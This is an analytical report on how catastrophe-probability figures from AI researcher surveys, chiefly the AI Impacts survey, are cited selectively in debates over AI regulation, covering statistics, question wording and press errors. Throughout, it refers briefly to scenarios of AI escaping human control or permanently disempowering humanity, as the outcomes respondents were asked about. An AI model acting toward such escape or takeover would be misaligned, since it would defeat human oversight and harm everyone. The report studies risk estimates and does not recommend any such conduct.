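# How advocates and opponents of AI regulation choose which catastrophe probabilities to cite

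## The figures and the choices open to anyone who cites them

Supporters and opponents of government regulation of artificial intelligence regularly quote estimates of the chance that the technology will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. These estimates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and remarks by well-known individuals, and they range from well under 1% to over 90%.

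One much-quoted source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, report the answers that 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues gave in October 2023. A writer could fairly draw either of these sentences from the results:

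- The median AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad.
- Up to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad.

Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would probably form a different picture of the field from a reader who saw only the other. They differ partly because a median and the share of respondents above a threshold measure different things, and partly because the questions differed. Grace and colleagues gave different versions to different random groups of respondents, and the 51% comes from a version about humans failing to control AI. In the 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median for that version is 10%, against 5% for the other two. An opponent of regulation could also accurately report that 68% of respondents thought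 good outcomes from highly advanced AI more likely than bad ones.

### What the terms mean

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and it spread in 2023 after the release of GPT-4. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed the warning. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

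People often state a p(doom) without saying which outcome they mean or by what date. Axios' article on the September episode, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) equates p(doom) with the chance of an existential catastrophe, and cites both the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

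Extinction, the death of all humans, needs to be distinguished from severe disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over the future. The AI Impacts survey combines them in one question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the team wanted to cover every scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, including those in which some people live on. Grace acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% refers to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the fraction is low.

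Suppose ten people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of answers is even, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which here is 16.3%. A threshold share is the percentage of people whose answer reaches a chosen level.

| Statistic | Value | A true sentence about the panel |
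|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | The typical panellist puts the risk at 5%. |
| Mean | 16.3% | On average, the panel puts the risk at about one in six. |
| Share at 10% or above | 40% | Four in ten see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. |
| Share answering zero | 20% | One in five sees no risk at all. |

The mean is more than three times the median because two people gave very high answers. If the person who said 70% had said 100%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and no other figure in the table would change. Threshold shares have a different weakness because the citer picks the threshold. Six of the ten panellists answered 5% or more, and six answered 5% or less, so either side can write a true sentence about "most of the panel". The wording also matters, since 40% of the panel said *at least* 10% but only 30% said *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results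 in different parts of their paper, a small slip that may still matter because people naturally give round numbers like 10%.

The panel is imaginary, but its spread of answers is realistic. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the survey's general extinction-or-disempowerment question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

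### The choices a citer makes

Before choosing a statistic, anyone citing a catastrophe probability has to choose the question, meaning the outcome, the time span and any conditions. "Catastrophe" can refer to very different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over three rounds, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses among catastrophic outcomes. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. A million deaths is roughly one eight-thousandth of humanity, and the financial threshold requires no deaths. Someone who wrote that experts see a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years would be reporting the study correctly, but a reader who had just seen the word "extinction" would almost certainly misunderstand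 the claim.

The figure also depends on which group was asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the gap from the researchers' 5% partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and partly to changes in the wording, answer format and date. Low figures are just as easy to find. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median of 0.38%, while AI experts gave 3%. But those forecasts were for extinction alone, by 2100. An opponent who compares 0.38% with the survey's 5% has changed the group, the outcome and the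 deadline at once, and the reader will probably attribute the whole difference to the superforecasters' skill.

People can now cite estimates from AI systems as well. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among human researchers. Kauk thinks the answers likely reflect training data, including published polls of experts. Anyone who cited them as independent support for the human figures would partly be counting the same opinions twice.

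Quoting named people instead of groups gives a writer even more figures to choose from. In a note to an essay, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects three estimates by AI researchers (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Hubinger's is over 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50%, with no time span in the statement that Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman records these differences, but a list of only the percentages would make Williams look seven times as worried as Hubinger. Because the 70% assumes no intervention, it may be well above Williams's overall estimate, and it bears on the case for regulation in a way that an unconditional figure does not.

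Even within a single remark, a writer can choose which part to quote. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". An advocate can accurately quote the first part and a sceptic the second.

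The last choice is how to paraphrase the finding, which is where accuracy most often fails. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This leaves out disempowerment, so the outcome is worse than the one the researchers were asked about. It also attaches the 5% to loss of control, although the version of the question about loss of control had a higher median, 10%.

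Critics of p(doom) make the same kind of mistake. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Shendruk also defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Axios reports that Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

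### When a citation is selective

Nobody can print every figure, so leaving something out is no fault in itself. A citation is selective when the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the source, or an equally good one, contain a figure that weakens the citer's conclusion?
2. Did the citer omit it?
3. Would it have changed what a reasonable reader concluded?

An advocate who writes only that four in ten members of the ten-person panel see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves out the 5% median, and readers who knew it would probably think the panel less alarmed. An opponent who writes only that one in five see no risk at all leaves out the four in ten. The two citations are equally selective. Adding one number would fix either ("the median was 5%, but four in ten said 10% or more"), so lack of space is seldom a good excuse.

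The third question keeps the test from becoming pedantic. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% both for extinction or disempowerment at any time and for the same outcome within 100 years, so omitting one of these figures would not change the reader's view. The second half of the first question, on equally good sources, takes more judgement. An advocate who cites the Harvard audience and ignores the much larger survey of researchers fails the test. The case for requiring a writer who cites the survey to mention the Harvard audience is much weaker.

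Misquotation is a different fault from selective citation, which can be accurate in every word. A misquotation gives a number, an outcome or a date that the source does not contain, as Gizmodo's opening line does. A reader can catch a misquotation by checking each sentence against the source, but catching a selective citation requires reading the parts of the source that the citer did not mention.

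A writer whose subject is loss of control has good reason to cite the 10% median from the loss-of-control question, provided the text names the question. Readers then know what the number measures and that other questions exist. If the writer presents the 10% as researchers' estimate of extinction risk in general, that reason no longer applies, and the two 5% medians become relevant omissions.

None of this depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. According to Axios, commentators widely read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Shendruk calls it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction. That may well be true, but a benefit is weak evidence of motive, and by the same reasoning any opponent of regulation who owns shares in an AI company would be suspect. People can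 also cite figures one-sidedly without intending to mislead, through haste, habit or reliance on someone else's summary.

### The two camps

In this report, advocates are people who want binding rules on advanced AI, and opponents are people who do not. Accelerationists, who want faster development, are a narrower group than opponents.

Many advocates of regulation work in the AI industry. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight. By October, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,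 2026). President Donald Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. That argument doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk, which may be partly why advocates have more occasion to cite such figures than opponents do.

A person's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether they support AI regulation. Several critics of the AI Impacts survey want more regulation of AI's current harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two researchers who object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. For some of them, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and Dietterich argues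 that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replies that finding out whether researchers believe in the risk is worth at least one survey.

People who take the risk seriously also criticise figures that help their own side. In *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, one participant called another's use of such surveys misleading. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted had responded, and the discussion also relied on a survey of safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The participant wrote that citing the safety researchers without a caveat was like using the views of specialists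 in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God. Grace defends the AI Impacts sample at length, but advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Some sceptics reject the numbers altogether, whichever side they favour. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and does not think that averaging many hunches improves them. The economist Tim Harford doubts that trading estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulation, yet still reports, "for what it's worth", that a panel of AI forecasting systems puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. His column also gives Hubinger's and Hinton's figures, so a writer who took only the forecasting systems' number from it would be citing a balanced source selectively.

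## Mean, median and share above 10% in one survey

The AI Impacts survey is a better test of how much the choice of statistic matters than a comparison of two surveys, where the people and the questions usually differ as well. Nearly all its respondents answered the same question about extremely bad outcomes, and the team has published a median, a mean and several threshold shares for it. The latest results are from October 2023. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

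### How the survey works

AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team emailed a random half of the previous year's authors, because it was sharing its address list with another survey, and 738 people responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach every author. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. Critics dispute whether this response rate, 15% of the working addresses, is high enough.

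Researchers do not need to be senior to publish at these venues. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so "published AI researchers" describes the group better than "leading experts".

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part. The team also paid respondents, hoping to attract those with no particular interest in the subject. It first offered $50 to about 1,000 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes.

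To keep the survey short, the team sent most questions to a random fraction of respondents, between 5% and 50%. These smaller groups should differ from the whole only by chance, but many results come from far fewer than 2,778 people. Each forecast of when AI will manage a particular task, such as folding laundry, is based on around 250 answers. The question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years received 655 answers. A writer who attributes either result to "a survey of 2,778 researchers" overstates the sample.

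### The question that everyone received

One question about catastrophe went to all respondents, and 2,704 of them answered it. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts gives both the median and the mean for each:

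| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as fast-growing human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The 5% and 9% in the last row are conditional on such machines existing, so a researcher who doubts they ever will could give a high answer here and still think an AI catastrophe unlikely overall. The question sets no deadline. It also gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so some respondents may have had lesser disasters in mind.

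The means add up to 100% because each person's answers do. The medians add up to only 75%, since the middle answer for one outcome may come from a different person than the middle answer for another. Adding medians therefore makes little sense. Doing so would put the chance of a bad outcome of either kind at 20%, while adding the means puts it at 27%.

Mixing the two columns is worse. An opponent of regulation could report the mean for extremely good outcomes and the median for extremely bad ones, 23% against 5%, which makes the good outcomes look almost five times as likely. An advocate could do the reverse and report 10% against 9%, which makes the two look almost equally likely. In either column alone, extremely good outcomes are two to three times as likely as extremely bad ones. I know of no good reason to mix the columns, and readers couldn't tell unless the writer labelled each figure.

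### How the answers spread out

The published threshold shares give a rough picture of how the 2,704 answers for "extremely bad" spread out. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that one in ten gave at least 25%. Subtraction yields the bands between them:

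| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

Citing the same survey, an advocate of regulation can write that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an opponent can write that most saw less than a 10% chance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% with unusual care. It keeps the phrase "at least", quotes the survey's wording for the outcome and states the condition that machines outperform humans at all tasks. It also uses the lowest of the four threshold shares in the survey paper rather than the 51%. But the same paragraph begins by claiming a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat,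 and 38% is weak support for a consensus. The 58% who gave at least 5% would have supported the claim better, though that is still a modest majority. The passage also omits the 5% median, which would probably have changed how some readers interpreted the 38%.

Advocates and opponents can also choose which subgroup to cite. Among respondents with at least 100 citations, 62% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. An advocate could therefore quote the well-cited researchers and an opponent the veterans, and each could claim to have picked the most knowledgeable people. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. That seems right, since the share among researchers with at least 10,000 citations was 56%, close to the figure for all respondents.

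The share who answered zero would help opponents of regulation most, but the 2023 paper does not give it. It can be at most 36%, because 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. For the previous round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% answered at least 10%, and immediately afterward that 25% answered zero.

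Those two shares leave 27% of the 2022 respondents with an answer above zero and below 10%, the range that contains the 5% median. Nearly twice as many gave 10% or more. An answer near 5% was therefore fairly uncommon in 2022, even though "the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%" is a natural way to express the median.

### "At least" and "more than"

In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The median was 5%, so no more than half can have given a higher answer. At least 7.8% of respondents, or more than 200 people, therefore chose the round number of exactly 5%. The claim that most researchers see "at least a 5% chance" is true, but it becomes false if "at least" is changed to "more than".

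By the same reasoning, the 51% in the journal paper must be the share of respondents who answered "at least" 10%, not more than 10%. The paper uses both phrases. The abstract says that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while the results section says that between 41% and 51% estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The 51% comes from the question about loss of control, which had a median of 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. An appendix chart also labels all four shares "10% or higher".

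AI Impacts made the same mistake when it publicised the results. Its social media post of 4 January 2024, reproduced in a DailyAI article, said that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". The article's own summary correctly says "at least a 10% chance".

The paper does not report how many people answered exactly 10%, so the true "more than 10%" shares are unknown and could easily be several points lower. A careful writer would use "at least", because "more than" makes researchers sound slightly more worried than they were, which helps advocates. Someone who copied "more than" from the paper can hardly be blamed for the error, though.

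### A trend that depends on the statistic

AI Impacts asked the question about extremely bad outcomes in both 2022 and 2023, about fourteen months apart:

| Statistic | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share at 10% or above | 48% | 38% |
| Number of answers | 559 | 2,704 |

An advocate could write that researchers' estimate of the risk held steady at 5%, while an opponent could use the same answers to write that it fell by about a third.

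The median did not change partly because so many people answer exactly 5%. In 2023, the share giving at least 5% could have been almost eight percentage points lower without changing the median. The median also doesn't depend on how far answers lie above it, so it can stay the same even when the number of very worried people changes.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall of ten percentage points in the share above 10%, because the usual margin of error for samples of these sizes is about four points for 2022 and two for 2023. The wider set of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain it either, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

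A difference in completion rates is harder to rule out. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents (76%) answered the question, compared with 97% in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to give up partway through the 2022 survey, that year's figures would be too high and the real fall would be smaller than it appears. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to rely heavily on a comparison of two rounds.

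The fall also did not occur on every question. On the two extinction-or-disempowerment questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the means barely changed, although only about 150 people answered each one in 2022. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Opponents who write that "concern fell" should say which question they mean.

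The choice of starting year also matters. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share of respondents giving at least a 50% chance to extremely bad outcomes rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median was 5% in both years. An advocate can therefore start in 2016 and report that the share of very pessimistic respondents tripled, while an opponent can start in 2022 and report a marked decline in the mean. Anyone describing a trend from this survey should probably give results from all three rounds, or at least explain the choice of starting year.

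### Optimists who see a risk of disaster

On the same question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people net optimists, and 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

About a third of all respondents were net optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction (the product of the first two figures). They made up more than half of everyone who gave that outcome at least 5%, so headlines about optimistic researchers and headlines about worried ones would largely describe the same people.

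A respondent might put 40% on good outcomes, 25% on a neutral one and 35% on bad ones, including 10% on the very worst. This person would count towards both the 68% who rated good outcomes more likely than bad and the 38% who gave the very worst at least 10%. They would still think a good outcome less likely than not, so an opponent of regulation who turned the 68% into "two-thirds of AI researchers expect AI to turn out well" would be misquoting the survey.

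Leaving out half of this result is hard to excuse, because the paper's abstract gives the 68% and the 48% in a single sentence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also reports both halves in one sentence, saying that most of the researchers remain optimistic while 37.8% to 51.4% see at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction.

### How the press read the median

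The preprint came out in January 2024, and Scientific American described that month's headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines present the median of a wide range of answers as a shared opinion, and some articles made worse errors.

IT Brew (2024) reported, with a "phew", that experts gave an "average estimate of 5%" for the chance of human extinction. Most people take "average" to mean the mean, which was 16.2% for the question the article seems to describe. The mistake makes the experts look much less worried than the mean would.

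BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* says "over 1,500" researchers believe there is a 5% chance of extinction. The number probably comes from the 58% of respondents, about 1,560 people, who gave *at least* 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Many of them gave far more than 5%, and the article's opening does not mention the 1,100 or so who gave less. The first error makes researchers seem less worried and the second makes them seem more worried, so it is hard to say which side the sentence favours.

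A 5% median is the middle respondent's estimate, but it can also be mistaken for the share of researchers who are worried, as in "only 5% of AI researchers expect a catastrophe". The survey also shows how many respondents gave high probabilities, and those shares are above 5%. In 2023, 10% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and in 2022, 9% gave at least 50%.

A correct summary of the survey need not be longer than an incorrect one. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority of respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of an extinction-level event if AI becomes smarter than humans. This summary includes the threshold and the condition, and makes clear that some researchers disagreed.

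Specialist writing can mislead in the other direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, says that researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It labels the statistic and the period correctly, but leaves severe disempowerment out of the outcome and omits the 5% median. A reader would probably think that a typical researcher puts the risk at about one in seven, when at least half of those who answered put it at 5% or less. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes in full the survey question it borrowed and reports the median, the mean and the number of answers.

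## How wording and answer format change the estimate

Each respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey received one of three randomly assigned questions about AI destroying or permanently disempowering humanity, so any difference in the answers too large to be chance must come from the wording.

All three described the outcome in the same words and differed only in the cause and the deadline, as AI Impacts shows by setting them side by side:

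- **Any AI cause:** "future AI advances" bring about that outcome.
- **Loss of control:** "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" brings it about.
- **Within 100 years:** "future AI advances" bring it about "within the next 100 years".

About half of the respondents answered the first question and a quarter answered each of the others. The two versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* give these results:

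| | Any AI cause | Loss of control | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 661 | 655 |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Share at 10% or above | 47% | 51% | 41% |

The figure in the last row changes by ten percentage points depending on the question. The loss-of-control question is the only one on which more than half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, so it is the only one that supports a claim about "most researchers".

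### Why loss of control drew a higher median

The first question covers every way AI could destroy humanity, including terrorists using it to design a weapon, while the second covers only cases where people lose control of AI. The first estimate should therefore be at least as high as the second, but the researchers' medians were 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

Much of this gap arises because respondents tend to answer in round numbers. In the first group, 47% answered at least 10%, so the median was another popular answer, 5%. If three or four more people in every hundred had answered 10%, the median would have doubled. In the loss-of-control group, 51% answered at least 10%, so the median was 10%. The mean is a better guide here, and it was only about a fifth higher for loss of control.

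That smaller gap is probably real. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had only about 150 answers to each question, but its medians were also 5% and 10%, and its means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

Rounding can't explain all of the difference between the two questions either. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general question and 29 for loss of control. Each range must start between zero and that question's median, so the upper end was at most 24% for the general question and at least 29% for loss of control. The wording therefore raised high answers as well as those near the middle.

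One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than a general category that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1983 paper, which the preprint cites. In one of their experiments, one group gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than another group gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The phrase "human inability to control" AI likewise gives respondents a specific story, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of their own.

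Some respondents may instead have read the second question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if people could not control advanced AI. Someone who thought loss of control unlikely could then reasonably give a higher number than for the first question. This reading was probably uncommon, because it would have doubled the answer of a researcher who put the chance of losing control at one in two, and the mean rose by much less than that. But a minority of respondents reading it this way could produce the whole gap. AI Impacts tried to catch misreadings in advance by having test respondents think aloud as they answered.

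The published results can't show whether respondents misjudged the probabilities or read the second question as conditional. Asking the same people both questions would help, because those who had misjudged the probabilities would probably correct the mistake, while those who had read the second question as conditional would keep their answers.

The researchers who estimated the total risk from AI gave a median of 5%, lower than the 10% estimate for loss of control alone. An advocate of regulation therefore can't use the 10% to argue that the total must be higher, though that reasoning would be sound for one person's beliefs. Subtracting one mean from the other doesn't give the risk from other causes, such as misuse, because the result would be below zero. An opponent would also go too far by treating the inconsistency as proof that the answers are meaningless, since the means differ by about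 three percentage points.

AI Impacts argues that because both narrower questions had medians of at least 5%, the whole sample must put the general risk at 5% or more. This assumes that respondents would rate the general risk at least as high as the narrower ones, and the loss-of-control answers are a reason to doubt that. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because the people who answered the general question were a random half of the sample.

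### Deadlines and other changes of format

Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean and the threshold share, as it should, but left the median at 5%. Taken at face value, the means imply that researchers place almost 90% of the risk within the next century. This is plausible because their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. However, the results would look much the same if respondents had paid little attention to the deadline.

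Adding a deadline to the question lowers the share of respondents whose estimates reach the threshold, which gives opponents a lower figure to cite. The deadline may help advocates more, because the median is still 5% and they can now say it applies to a period that includes the lives of readers' children.

The format of the answer seems to matter more than the deadline. When everyone divided 100 points among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. When the team asked a random half of the same people directly about extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause, the mean was 16.2%. The first figure is surprisingly low, because that question was conditional on AI surpassing people at every task, and its worst category is, if anything, broader.

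Perhaps dividing up 100 points reminds people of the other outcomes, while a question about one disaster makes them focus on it. But the same two questions had means of 14% and 15.7% in 2022, so format can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, an opponent can cite 9% and an advocate 16.2% from largely the same people. Grace and colleagues call the answers to their extinction questions "mostly consistent" and close to those for extremely bad outcomes, which is fair for the medians but overstates how closely these two means agree.

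The researchers' forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. Some respondents were asked for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years. Asking about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks* moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical.

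Some wording changes made no difference. For example, adding research on biased AI to a list of examples of safety research did not change respondents' views on how much society should prioritise such research. It is hard to know in advance which changes will matter, so it is worth testing several, as AI Impacts does.

### Extinction joined to disempowerment

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the survey can't show how combining them affects the answers. One researcher may answer 5% while thinking only of extinction, and another may reach 5% by adding a 0.1% chance of extinction to a 4.9% chance that people survive but permanently lose power to machines. The results record both answers as 5%, so the median for extinction alone could be anywhere between zero and 5%.

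AI Impacts suspects that the extinction part is small because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. Neither observation is enough to estimate its size. Grace also points out that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so shortening the result to "extinction" can mislead. A reader might picture an engineered virus, while a respondent may have been thinking of machines gradually taking over every important decision.

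The survey team has not always followed its own advice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* presents these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the preprint's results table describes them as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Journalists who left out disempowerment could therefore reasonably say that they were copying the researchers.

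The size of the distortion is unknown. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%, counting all causes. That ratio doesn't carry over to the AI Impacts results, because the tournament defined catastrophe as mass death rather than disempowerment. It does show how much estimates for two outcomes can differ when forecasters consider each one separately.

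Shortening the outcome to "extinction" mostly helps advocates, because it applies the full 5% to extinction when the question also covered a permanent loss of human power. Opponents can misuse the combined wording by dismissing the 5% because the survey never asked about AI causing extinction alone. That is a poor reason, since most people would regard a permanent loss of human power as a disaster. Kauk uses "existential risk" as a short label, which is better because specialists generally include more than extinction in the term, though many readers will probably still think of extinction. Asking respondents how much of their answer referred to everyone dying would clear up most of the uncertainty.

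### The "1 in X" test

A test on the public produced a far larger effect than any in the AI Impacts survey. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the full report on the tournament, describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster.

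| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First estimate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by a factor of almost a million. An opponent of regulation could selectively report that educated members of the public put the chance of AI causing extinction at 1 in 30 million, and an advocate could just as selectively report that they put it at 2%.

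Both low medians are slightly below the odds of a newborn becoming president. The examples may have led many respondents to place extinction near the unlikely end of the list. But asking for a percentage also gives respondents a cue, because people mostly think first of whole numbers between 1 and 99.

The test also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which mattered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating them by showing one group rare events written as tiny percentages and another group common events, such as a die landing on five, written as "1 in 6".

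In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace doubts that this test undermines the researchers' answers. She argues that a respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% meant a tiny number, the many answers of 10% or 50% would also be hard to interpret. As far as Grace knew in October 2025, researchers had observed the effect only once, and no replication appears to have come out since. Even if the effect is real, the lower estimates may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

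The argument about whole numbers shows only that researchers were probably not rounding a tiny number up to 5%. The college graduates were probably not doing that either, but they may have had no settled number in mind and worked one out from whatever the question offered. If AI researchers do the same, changing the format could shift the whole distribution of their answers, including those of 10% and 50%.

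Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events sharply lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought more about the subject should give lower numbers. In the preprint, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9% on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This is better evidence, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about the subject more because they are already worried.

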